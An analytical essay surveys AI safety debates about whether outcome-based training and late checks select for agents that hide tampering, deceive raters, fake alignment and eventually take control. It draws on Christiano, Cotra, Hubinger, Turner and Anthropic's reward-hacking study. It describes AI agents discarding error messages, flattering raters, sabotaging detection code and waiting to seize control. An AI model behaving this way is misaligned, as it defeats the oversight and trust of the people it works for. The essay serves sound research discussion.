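Suppose a firm trains an agent to write software for its online shop. Christiano compares two ways of grading the code. In process-based grading, the firm would read the code and the agent's explanation of its decisions. In outcome-based grading, it would run the code, monitor its use of computing power and look at what users report in the first hour after release. He expects firms will often feel pushed towards outcomes, because running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful test that matters more as engineers improve and reviewers can judge fewer of their decisions.

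Judging the agent by evidence from the first hour after release rewards good code, but also code that makes the evidence look good. If a new checkout page fails on some phones, the agent can fix the fault, or it can discard the error messages and send complaints to a folder nobody reads. Either way, no problems show up in the first hour. Christiano thinks small cases of such tampering are likely and not a big deal. He guessed "wildly" that there was a 40% chance of it becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

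The firm discovers some of the tampering later. It may talk to customers directly, notice that they aren't coming back, or see that someone must have faked the figures for computing power. It will be tempted to label those releases as bad and add them to the training data. Christiano points out that a model can fit the new data either by learning not to tamper or by learning to avoid only the tampering that the firm would later discover. In the second case, events weeks after release influence how the agent writes code, although the firm only wanted a working checkout page.

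Christiano describes this as a kind of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples without learning the rule the developers intended. Hiding a fault mostly takes skill at writing software, so the agent doesn't need to be a good strategist. If the firm keeps training away every problem it can find and correct, the remaining failures will be ones it can't correct, which in his account could include AI systems permanently taking control.

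### How late checks select for concealment

A simple example shows the selection at work. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. Suppose, then, that 5% of policies tamper but hide it from late checks, and that the other 95% tamper carelessly. In each round, the checks catch half of the careless policies, and training removes those it catches. After $n$ rounds, the share of patient policies, the ones that hide their tampering, is

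$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5^{\,n}}$$

| Rounds of late checks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patient policies | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% | 98% |

Patient policies take over in this example because the others disappear, not because any policy becomes more patient. A better check speeds this up. If the check caught 90% of careless policies per round, patient ones would make up 84% after two rounds.

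The example so far has no honest policies, so the firm could only lose. Suppose that 5% of policies are honest, 5% are patient and 90% tamper carelessly. After five rounds with a 50% detection rate, 39% are honest, 39% are patient and 22% are careless. The checks greatly reduce the share of careless policies, but honest and patient policies pass them equally often, so the ratio between the two never changes. If honest policies had started at 20%, they would outnumber the patient ones four to one after any number of rounds. The firm sees the share of releases it catches fall from 45% to 11%, but it can't tell from that figure how much of the improvement is due to honesty. Redwood Research makes the more general point that AI systems with very different motivations can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

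Early scores can shift the ratio toward patient policies, which still tamper with the first hour's reports and so may score higher than honest ones. If this makes their weight grow 10% faster per round, equal shares become 62% patient and 38% honest after five rounds. But a check that catches even a few patient policies helps a great deal over time. If it catches 10% of them per round and early scores give them no advantage, honest policies outnumber them by 1.7 to 1 after five rounds and by 8 to 1 after twenty. When both effects are present, they nearly cancel out. The argument is therefore much weaker if the firm sometimes makes checks that the agent can't anticipate.

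In real training, these policies would be habits of one model, and new habits could appear. The starting shares also matter a lot, but nobody knows what they would be or whether concealment would appear at all.

### Concealment without foresight

An agent can hide its tampering from a late check without predicting the check. Suppose the firm waited a month and then penalised releases that had left a backup of the error log, so training made the agent more likely to overwrite the backup. The agent may now do this out of habit, without expecting anyone to read the log. If the firm starts interviewing customers instead, the habit will no longer hide the tampering, whereas an agent that predicts how it will be checked could adapt.

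Being able to plan is also different from caring about a distant result. A language model can describe how a company might gain market share over ten years without any tendency to make that happen. Christiano notes that language models learn a good deal about how the world works over long periods just from predicting the next word. He expects developers could quickly fine-tune capable systems to pursue distant goals, because the systems would already have much of the necessary knowledge.

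Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. By this definition, an agent that reliably hides its faults from a check made a month later has a goal that reaches at least a month ahead, whatever is going on inside it. But they call a goal long-term only if the planning it requires is similar in time span, complexity and number of agents to the planning needed to take over the world. Hiding a fault in a checkout page requires far less. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how far a short-term goal can extend before it becomes dangerous.

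They argue, with an example of their own, that short training tasks don't produce long-range scheming. A software-writing AI learns to pass tests, and after training it also writes the tests for its own future work. Suppose it could write one faulty test that loses it the point for the current task but makes the next ten easier. With invented numbers, honest work scores 1 now and 0.8 on each later task, for a total of 9. The faulty test scores 0 now and 1 on each later task, for a total of 10. An agent that maximised the total would write the faulty test. But training scored each task separately, so it favoured honest work, which scores higher on the current task.

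This reasoning is sound as long as the reward for a task is final when the task ends. Christiano's firm changes the reward weeks later, so the agent also learns to optimise what happens in those weeks.

Christiano describes a second route to long-term goals, which does not depend on late findings. A model that happened to have some long-term goal, and understood that it was in training, would have a reason to score well so that training would not change the goal. Many long-term goals would lead to high scores this way, but very few short-term goals would. He called the idea speculative and gave about a 25% chance that it would become a serious problem that resisted simple fixes and arose early enough to matter.

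Edelman replied that an agent with a suitable short-term goal can learn over many episodes how to score well, while an agent with some other goal has to work out how by reasoning within each episode. He expected the first to do better because it can draw on more experience. He also thought the problem would have to arise extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help a lot, but warned that developers might still be unable to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

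### Why short tasks might suit AI best

Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a capable AI with long-term goals, but they doubt it would have a decisive advantage over people who use short-term AI systems. They compare long-range planning to weather forecasting, where heavy computation helps most over days to weeks. Further ahead, chance matters so much that sophisticated models do little better than simple rules. If business and politics work the same way, an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

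They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Christiano thinks we can learn almost nothing from this, since firms choose executives imperfectly and experience also matters. The scores don't measure how much better a more able person would do in these jobs.

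Their argument about training is stronger. Suppose that an agent receives a reward only after $H$ steps and has a probability $p$ of reaching a dead end at each step. Its chance of reaching the end is

$$(1-p)^H$$

With $p$ at 1%, the agent succeeds on 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. Training has very little to reinforce when the agent almost never succeeds. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks with clear scores.

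In the discussion, Barak described how this could work at a software company. Managers set the strategy. One AI proposes a feature and names the metric it should improve, such as a page's loading time. Other AIs write the code, test it, release it to some users and measure the result. Each has its own objective. The tester, for example, is rewarded for finding bugs. No single system aims to please the managers in the long run. Barak also doubted that the firm would keep training the code-writing system on its own releases. He thought it might be better to keep it "disinterested" about how people use its code.

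That would remove Christiano's mechanism, but it would also discard a useful source of training data. Cursor already trains its coding agent on live reactions, although it usually collects them within an hour.

Christiano agreed that firms would split up the work and reward each system for short-term results. He was less sure that the systems would check each other honestly. A tester rewarded for finding serious problems would exaggerate them if it could get away with it, and training it on exaggerations discovered later would again reward it for looking further ahead. He compared the managers to people with no technical background overseeing the senior engineers building Amazon, who care only about looking good that day. He thought success would depend on how much more the AI systems understand than the people in charge.

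The uncertainty of long-range forecasts does little to protect the firm in the checkout example, because the agent only has to predict which records someone will examine next month. That is easy if the firm examines the same ones every time.

### Whether the firm would notice and respond

Edelman's main objection was that firms would have to ignore the problem Christiano describes. Hidden faults eventually cost money, and he expected people to notice at least some of the consequences and become alarmed. He compared using such an AI to employing a dishonest worker or keeping shoddy accounts. Both are serious risks for the company itself, so real companies take costly steps to avoid them.

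Christiano accepted that risky tampering would almost certainly affect the firm's profits. But he thought that if a problem was common enough to be expensive, developers could often fix it by fine-tuning the model. This answers part of Edelman's objection, because fine-tuning on the discovered cases favours better concealment. A firm that finds the cause of a loss and acts quickly can therefore still make the remaining tampering harder to find.

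If a late check shows that the agent diverted complaints, the firm can send complaints through a system the agent can't alter. That kind of tampering then no longer raises the agent's early score, and the fix doesn't reward the agent for hiding it from next month's check. The firm could also keep some late checks out of training and use them only to decide whether to withdraw a model. This gives the agent fewer chances to learn what those checks miss, though repeatedly withdrawing models until one passes would still select for concealment.

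Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that if most of the harm falls on other people, each business will prefer a cheap fix that makes the visible problem go away, as with the overuse of antibiotics. Edelman agreed that this would be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on others, but guessed that users and employers would bear much of it. Christiano accepted a 75% chance that the problem wouldn't arise under current methods and found 90% plausible, but thought 99% would be hard to defend.

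### Revising every reward as late as possible

Developers might extend an agent's planning horizon on purpose. In a separate discussion, Ajeya Cotra, who also studies risks from advanced AI, argued that they would routinely revise the rewards for all of an agent's work, whether or not they had caught it cheating. Even for a task that lasted only an hour, they would give an immediate reward based on their best guess, then keep correcting it as more information came in. This would teach the agent to plan further ahead without slowing its training.

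Suppose a release gets a score of 0.8 on its first day. After a week, users have reported bugs and the developers lower the score to 0.6. After a month, it is clear that other programmers can't maintain the code, and the score drops to 0.3. Training first reinforces the release with a reward of 0.8, then applies corrections of −0.2 and −0.3. These add up to 0.3, so the total reinforcement matches the last score. The reward for this hour-long task therefore depends on what happens in the month after release.

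Much of this would be good for the firm, because an agent that considers next month's maintenance writes better code. But the same corrections reward anything else that raises next month's rating, including influence over the raters. Another participant in the discussion replied that the method might lead a model to care about outcomes months ahead, which seemed close to what a major danger would require.

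Late corrections also concern actions by an older version of the model. Cursor avoids this problem by collecting fresh reactions after each update. Developers can give more weight to old actions that the current model would still take, but these weights become less reliable as the two versions become more different. So late corrections probably work best when the model changes slowly or the same kinds of decision keep coming up.

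An agent trained on revised rewards doesn't necessarily care about the revisions. It might learn to write tidy code because tidy code scored well, then write it even if no one will ever revise the score. One critic of Cotra's wider argument similarly argued that a model that values not hurting people, rather than the reward it received for avoiding harm, has no reason to care if the recorded reward later changes.

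Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that does pursue reward, the *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, which chooses actions that lead to more reward in the current training episode. If it knew that developers would revise its score for a month, and counted those revisions as part of the episode, it would have a reason to influence what they found in that time. Redwood Research also considers *retroactive reward*, which arrives long after the work, and asks whether a reward-seeking model would know and care about it. Developers could try to encourage good behaviour by promising that a much more capable AI will one day judge and reward it, but the promise might also lead the model to try to shape the future judge.

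### What training on longer tasks changes

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, reinforcement learning had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings. Barak predicted that an AI able to drive from New York to Los Angeles would break the trip into short stages rather than learn by attempting the whole trip and receiving a reward only on arrival. Developers now routinely train agents with a single reward after dozens of steps, but research from 2026 supports both Barak's doubts about that method and his preference for stages.

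*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) compares training methods on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of short tasks but only 53.5% of long ones. A method that also gave credit for reaching milestones succeeded on 96.8% of short tasks and 92.9% of long ones. The signal from a final reward seems to weaken with task length, as Barak and Edelman expected, though long tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

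*Tev* (2026) applies a similar idea to much harder work. Its 1,170 training environments measure the agent's progress, which the method turns into a reward for each step. This made it possible to train on some otherwise intractable tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam test when each model had five attempts. The training data was related to that test, but the model also improved on separate tasks done in a terminal.

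Another approach is to lengthen the episodes gradually. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learned from long example trajectories split into parts, then trained with reinforcement learning under progressively longer time limits. It did substantially better than strong competing systems on extremely long tasks, and the improvement carried over to other coding work. Because the method has several components, this result alone doesn't show how much the longer time limits contributed.

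The best reward schedule may also depend on model size. In one study that *The Horizon Gap* (2026) covers, smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards. Models may also be able to learn long-range planning without reinforcement learning. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) calls current agents weak at such planning and examines whether models can learn it from examples, for instance by combining common short skills into long plans that are rare in the data.

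These experiments measure whether agents complete long tasks. An agent that cares only about its final score could get the same results as one that wants its software to succeed for years. The results therefore support the claim that training can extend the ability to plan, but they provide little evidence about whether it also leads agents to care about distant results. Rewarding milestones doesn't settle this question either, because if each step earns a reward equal to the progress it adds, the rewards add up to the total progress, and an agent can still gain by giving up a little progress now for more later.

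### The 2025 dispute over long-range goals

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, treats ability and goals as much more closely linked. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes the danger in four steps:

1. Developers can make a lot of money by training models to influence the world over long periods, for example by running a company. Such tasks reward gaining resources and power.
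2. Doing them well requires an agent that pursues goals consistently over the long term, so enough of this training is likely to produce one.
3. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' aims, so that training leaves their own goals alone.
4. Once an agent is pretending, rewards based on outcomes no longer put pressure on its goals, which can stay bad or get worse.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of this process being catastrophic at 20% to 25%. In late 2025, he still considered it the most concerning of his three reasons to expect models to generalise badly, but wrote that developers had barely begun the first two steps. He pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business, as a sign of where training was heading. A model trained on similar tasks would be rewarded for acquiring resources and keeping itself running.

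Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI chief executives don't rule out the first step. A company might train an AI manager because it is cheap, even if it plans no better than a person. The second step is less certain, since an agent could carry out a ten-month plan because its instructions say so, then drop it as soon as the instructions change. Hubinger predicts that, with enough training, agents won't just be acting out a character they picked up from human writing, as he thinks current models largely do.

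A commenter named Adrià disputed the third and fourth steps. Adrià argued that most mathematically possible agents might pretend, but developers start with models that have learned from human writing. If those models learn early on to accept correction, they will probably continue to accept it. Developers can also look beyond outcomes by examining a model's internal activity and having other models read its written reasoning. Adrià agreed that selection for pursuing goals over long tasks would make agents optimise harder, but doubted that it would overcome the effects of early training and oversight.

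Hubinger replied that good starting habits help only if they are compatible with high reward. If a task can't be done well without seeking power, every model that scores highly will seek power. He also doubted that written reasoning would reveal all sabotage, because a model could spoil an experiment by reversing a sign. Detecting a bad goal also doesn't remove it. If developers train the model until the detector finds no problem, they may only teach the model to avoid detection, much as Christiano's firm may only teach its agent to tamper in ways that late checks miss. Adrià expected developers could do a significant amount of this training without ill effects.

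Hubinger wants researchers to study the question with *model organisms*, which are models given a particular fault so that researchers can examine it safely. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same software tasks, scoring one copy's work after an hour and the other's after a simulated month. They would then give both copies a new task with a shortcut that raises the early score but causes damage after a day, three weeks or six months, and ask both to predict the damage. If their predictions were equally good but only the second copy avoided the three-week damage, the later scoring would have changed what the model acts on, not just what it can foresee. If the second copy also accepted a lower early score to avoid damage at six months, the effect would have spread beyond the month that training scored.

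## Cotra's scenario of a model trained on human feedback across many tasks

Hubinger worries about the goals a model might acquire while people reward it for getting things done. Ajeya Cotra had worked through a similar question three years earlier, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. She concludes that AI systems would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions all held:

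1. Companies keep building the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could overpower humanity.
2. Training on human feedback across many tasks keeps working as the models and tasks grow, until a model can advance science by itself.
3. Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special efforts, and doesn't claim they are true. In the comments, she put her overall probability of "doom" from AI at about 25%. She also simplified the story. In reality, she expected slower progress, more specialised models and no clear line between training a model and using it.

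### How Magma trains and rates Alex

Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on an enormous range of tasks. Raters judge the software Alex writes on its speed, bugs and style, and Alex's answers on whether they seem true and helpful. The reward for business advice depends on both how promising the ideas sound and how well they work when people try them. Some games include a chance to cheat without the opponent noticing, and Magma may give a win by cheating a much lower score than an honest loss.

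When researchers notice bad behaviour, such as a deceptive answer, they create new examples that tempt Alex to repeat it, penalise Alex when it does, and then test Alex on temptations it hasn't seen. Cotra expects this training to eventually get Alex to pass every safety test Magma can devise. The table separates her premises from her inferences.

| Step | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alex does many tasks well and behaves acceptably in tests | Premise | Magma trains it for both |
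| Alex can make creative plans in unfamiliar situations | Premise | It couldn't advance science otherwise |
| Alex understands how people train and rate it | Inference | Its tasks are full of evidence about this |
| Deceiving raters sometimes earns more than honesty | Inference | Raters make mistakes that Alex can predict |
| Training finds the strategy that earns more | Inference | Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the model, favours higher reward |
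| Alex seizes control once it can | Inference | Control would serve almost any goal it might have |

Cotra's summary combines the fourth and fifth rows, though a footnote separates them. The two rows need different evidence, because training may never find a strategy that would earn more reward.

### Why Alex would understand its raters

Cotra uses the term *situational awareness* for a model's understanding of what it is, how people trained it and how its actions affect them. People would constantly correct Alex and talk to it, and Magma would probably tell it that it was a model whose job was to be helpful. Magma also wants Alex to do machine-learning research, which includes writing reward signals for models much like itself. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Hiding all evidence of the model's situation would remove much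 of Alex's commercial value.

Cotra made this forecast in 2022, when she thought GPT-3 had little situational awareness. It has held up fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to work out how their evaluation scored them, although METR had to infer that motive.

### Why honesty would earn less

Cotra calls Alex's expected strategy *playing the training game*. Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly goes against the researchers' intentions whenever that earns more reward.

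Dishonesty can increase Alex's reward only if raters sometimes score a dishonest answer above an honest one and Alex can tell when they will. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get higher ratings by not saying so. Today's raters presumably have mistaken beliefs too, and Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing to them. Alex could also flatter its raters, or improve the results they notice while worsening others. When managing Magma's supply chain, for example, it could raise daily efficiency by cutting protection against rare but very costly shortages.

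Even a small bonus for dishonesty can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose that two of eight attempts flatter the rater and score 1, while six equally good but honest attempts score 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so the flattering attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the honest ones −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the honest attempts had scored 0. Attempts usually differ in other ways, and those differences can outweigh a small bonus on any one task, but a bonus that recurs over thousands of tasks can still shape the policy. The model could learn to flatter this way without understanding anything about training, so the calculation is stronger evidence that training could teach a specific bad habit than that it could teach a general strategy.

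Cotra doubts that better rating would make honesty the best strategy. In the essay's *Appendices*, she considers having better-informed people judge how Alex treats less-informed ones. For example, sixth-graders might rate its honesty with third-graders, ninth-graders might rate its honesty with sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might learn to be honest in case somebody better informed is checking. But she expects it to realise that the chain stops at the best raters Magma can find, and to behave as if those people were always rating it. Planted temptations have a similar limit, because Alex might discover a security hole that depends on knowledge Magma's engineers lack and conclude that they couldn't have planted it.

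Magma would have to remove every situation in which Alex could see that deception would increase its reward just for honesty to do as well as playing the training game. This standard is demanding partly because Cotra treats Alex as a nearly perfect maximiser of reward. A less thorough model might not exploit opportunities for deception that were rare or hard to find.

### Why punishment might teach patience

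While Magma is firmly in control, the damage may be modest. Cotra compares Alex's behavior to the way employees, advertisers and politicians present themselves. Her main concern is what Alex does after Magma releases many copies that do research faster than people can follow. If Alex wanted reward, permanent control of its own scores would let it receive the maximum indefinitely. If it wanted something else, control would let it prevent people from retraining it.

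Suppose Magma catches a failed attempt to take control and punishes it heavily. With invented numbers, let ordinary work earn 0.8, a successful takeover 1 and a failed attempt $-P$. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt earns more than ordinary work on average when

$$p - (1-p)P > 0.8 \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{0.8+P}{1+P}$$

The required chance of success is 90% when $P$ is 1, 98% when $P$ is 9 and 99.8% when $P$ is 99. Harsher punishment makes a reward-maximising Alex wait for better odds, but a high enough chance of success would always make an attempt worthwhile, because nobody could punish a takeover that had succeeded. Researchers would also see fewer warning signs while Alex waited.

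If Alex's chances never came near 99.8%, though, the punishment would have worked. It becomes dangerous when combined with Cotra's first assumption, under which companies keep making Alex more powerful.

### Four goals that fit the same ratings

Suppose Alex writes the battery report and gets a high rating. It might be pursuing the accurate picture of the market that the company wanted, the rater's approval, the recorded reward, or something else that a high score helps it achieve. The table shows how these goals would lead to different behavior in three situations.

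| Goal | The rater believes a wrong sales figure | Alex can secretly raise its recorded score | Nobody will rate the report or use it for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture of the market | Gives the right figure | Leaves the score alone | Still checks the figures |
| The rater's approval | Gives the rater's figure | Leaves the score alone | Has no reason to check |
| Reward itself | Gives the rater's figure | Raises the score | Has no reason to check |
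| Something else, helped by high scores | Gives the rater's figure | Raises the score if that is safe | Pursues the other goal |

If the raters judge every training task correctly and Alex can't tamper with its score, all four goals can produce the same reports. When raters make mistakes, a model that openly pursues the intended outcome scores lower. Cotra therefore expects training to push Alex away from that goal, or at least from acting on it openly. Alex could still want to help people, and deceive its raters now so that it can help later. It would then behave in training just like a model with quite different aims.

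Cotra accepts that a wish to help is more likely than a random goal, because it would have earned reward early in training. But curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly would have earned reward too. A real model might also have a mixture of these motives, or habits that don't form any goal.

### When raters' mistakes are predictable

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a narrower version of the claim that honesty earns less. Their agent only answers questions, some of them about facts that the developers can't observe. The result depends on four definitions:

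- An answer is *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible average reward under every change in its circumstances that the analysis considers.
- The *evaluator* makes its own best guess at the right answer. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches that guess and 0 if it doesn't.
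- The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some question in training, its likeliest guess differs from the likeliest truth, given everything the agent observes.

If $Y$ is the true answer, $E$ the evaluator's guess and $x$ what the agent observes, including the question, a learnable mistake means that

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid x)$$

Here $\arg\max_y$ is the answer $y$ with the highest probability. The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent gives the answer it expects the evaluator to give, and Friedl and colleagues call it an *evaluation simulator*.

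Suppose someone asks the agent whether battery sales in Italy rose last year. Based on its reading, the agent thinks there is a 90% chance they fell. The rater relies on an outdated table and has an 80% chance of believing they rose. Saying that sales fell earns 0.2 on average, while saying they rose earns 0.8.

Now suppose the rater knows the truth but accidentally records the opposite 20% of the time. Saying sales fell then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the honest answer has the highest expected reward. The policy can't learn to exploit these accidents because they are random, which fits the earlier finding that policies can learn to exploit only systematic errors.

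The theorem's conclusion about behaviour follows almost directly from the reward, since an agent that earns 1 for matching the evaluator does best by matching it. It is harder to prove that the agent knows when the evaluator's answer is false. For this, Friedl and colleagues rely on a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to every change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. Such an agent is being dishonest when it gives the false answer, whereas a less capable agent might simply be wrong.

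An agent counts as dishonest here if it gives even one dishonest answer. If raters are predictably wrong about 1% of questions, a dishonest agent may still answer the other 99% honestly. If an agent that was always honest lost 0.6 on each question in that 1%, as in the Italian example, it would lose only 0.006 per question on average. Such an agent is less than robustly capable in the theorem's sense, but real training also stops short of the best possible policy.

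"Simulator" describes only the agent's answers, not how it produces them. An agent might predict the evaluator every time, or it might tell the truth except on a few topics where it has learned what raters want to hear. The two agents could give identical answers throughout training, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has adopted a general strategy like the one Cotra describes.

The proof also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the agent's reward. But in Wen and colleagues' study, the model's arguments changed what people believed, and the agent in the CUDA example could hide evidence from its rater. Long tasks give an agent more ways to mislead its rater, so honesty may be even harder to reward there, though the theorem doesn't cover such cases. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and developers use the same concepts, and that the agent gives one best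 guess instead of a probability.

A second theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in the training set as sound or faulty, but would miss subtle faults in deliberately deceptive code. An agent that reports faults and one that predicts the engineer's labels both get perfect scores in training, but they behave differently on the deceptive code. If the training method does not favor one agent over another when both are robustly capable in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's labels.

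Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent, and the "may" doesn't imply any particular probability. Training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, so it could favour the honest agent, but the developers would need some reason to believe this. Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for such a reason inside the model, for example by giving feedback based on methods that interpret its internal activity.

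### Turner's objection: rewarding a model need not make it want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the common expectation that very capable models trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. If people had rewarded such an agent for eating pizza, it would give up the pizza to get the reward.

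Turner doesn't expect training to produce agents like this. On his account, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to update the network, strengthening whatever processing led to the rewarded action. If an agent earned its reward by checking sales figures, the update makes it more inclined to check sales figures, but doesn't necessarily make it want the reward itself.

Turner objected in the comments on Cotra's essay, asking why a model would come to value the thing that reinforces its behaviour. He noted that some neuroscientists know brain stimulation can produce a strong reward, but they don't wire up their own brains. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about what Alex would ultimately value. She claimed that training would favour working out how to get the most reward over always doing the nice thing, and that models with many different motives could follow the reward-seeking strategy.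 Turner asked what would select for that strategy, since designers wouldn't throw away an impressive model because it missed some reward. Cotra answered that she meant selection by gradient descent rather than by the designers.

Cotra's reply makes the dispute depend heavily on what the model tries. Training can reinforce thinking about reward only if the model sometimes does it and scores higher as a result. She expects Alex to have learned about reward from its reading before reinforcement learning begins, and perhaps to start maximising it almost at once. If Alex successfully tampered with its score, the update would strengthen whatever had led it to try.

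Turner's objection also applies more strongly to some of the four goals than to others. An agent earns high scores on ordinary tasks partly by pleasing the rater, so his mechanism could easily strengthen a tendency to seek approval. The mechanism gives less reason to expect an agent to abandon its work to edit a number in a database.

In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't use a learned model of the environment to plan. GRPO is also such a method, so the argument is relevant to most of the training in the earlier cases. The argument is still disputed. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, notes that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter.

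### A mostly helpful model with some exploits

A reader posting as Not Relevant replied to Cotra that much of what people want, such as not hurting anyone, almost never conflicts with getting a good rating. A model might learn roughly what people want early in training and keep improving, while picking up some tricks for the cases where the ratings are wrong. By the time it understood its own training, it would already be earning high rewards, so there would be little pressure to replace these motives with a concern for reward. A takeover would then go against a large part of what the model cared about.

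Cotra disagreed about the pressure because she thought that in nearly every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking explicitly about reward and being slightly less than fully forthright. Whenever a model's wish to help conflicted with its final score, pursuing the score would earn more reward, so training would gradually give that motive priority. Not Relevant found the point about constant pressure "pretty convincing" but asked whether it would be easier for a model to learn each exploit separately or to derive them all by reasoning about reward. Even if a model did reason about reward, seeking it might become only one of several motives.

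I expect that whether the model learns to predict its raters depends on how varied their mistakes are. If raters mostly overvalue length and confidence, the model can get most of the extra reward by writing long answers and sounding confident, so it has little use for a general ability to predict raters. That ability becomes much more useful if raters have different blind spots on every task. Raters' errors are probably more varied in long professional tasks than in short chats, which makes Cotra's outcome more plausible there, but none of the studies so far measured this.

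Researchers also disagree about whether early lessons last. Children who learn not to steal usually stay honest as adults, even when they could get away with theft. Cotra doubts that Alex would be similar, because it would know a lot about the world, and perhaps about reward, before anyone began rewarding it. Adrià later argued, against Hubinger, that early habits of accepting correction would probably persist.

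Another commenter, dsj, described how deception could appear suddenly even if abilities improved smoothly. A model might repeatedly consider deceiving people and reject the idea because they would probably catch it, then start deceiving them once its chances of success were good enough. Its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. As dsj acknowledged, this assumes that the model is already trying to get reward, which Turner disputes.

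Cotra also described evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would take a model that could recognise red objects, reward it for approaching them, and correctly predict that it would instead do something else, such as approach purple ones. If they could make many such predictions in different areas, she would have more reason to think that training might predictably produce a model that does something other than play the training game.

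### What happened when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) tested how cheating in training affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through specially written documents or through its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that the test system counts as success.

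The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real ones in about half of its answers. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users in some tests.

After ordinary safety training based on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in that training but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using a wider range of situations in safety training, or telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting. Anthropic calls the last method *inoculation prompting*. It reduced the later misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated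 in more than 99% of cases.

The experiment gives some support to Cotra's concern that habits learned by exploiting a score can have wider consequences. The result of the safety training also resembles her third assumption, because Magma's tests would show good behavior in familiar situations and miss problems elsewhere. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so the study provides little evidence about how often a model would find such a strategy unaided. The rewards also came from automatic tests, not human raters, and the researchers didn't test whether punishing failed attempts teaches patience.

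Inoculation prompting is harder to reconcile with the simple view that reward alone determines a model's goals. The model earned reward for the same kinds of cheating with and without permission to cheat, but generalised very differently. This fits Turner's view that the effect of reward depends on what processing it strengthens. Cheating may have counted as following instructions when it was permitted and as breaking the rules when it wasn't. The result is still consistent with Cotra's claim about behaviour, because the model took the high-scoring shortcut nearly every time in both cases. It also wouldn't meet her test with the red and purple objects, because the training did produce the behaviour it rewarded.

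Phan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra cheated far less when told to "submit your own work". A model that aimed only for a high score would have little reason to respond to this reminder unless it inferred that cheating would lower its score. A model that aimed to follow instructions would respond because the reminder made clear what people wanted. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep the reminder but make it clear to the model that the grader would still give full marks for cheating.

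## Rewarding each step by its expected usefulness

Most of the methods so far reward an agent for how its finished work looks or turns out. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued for process-based grading instead.

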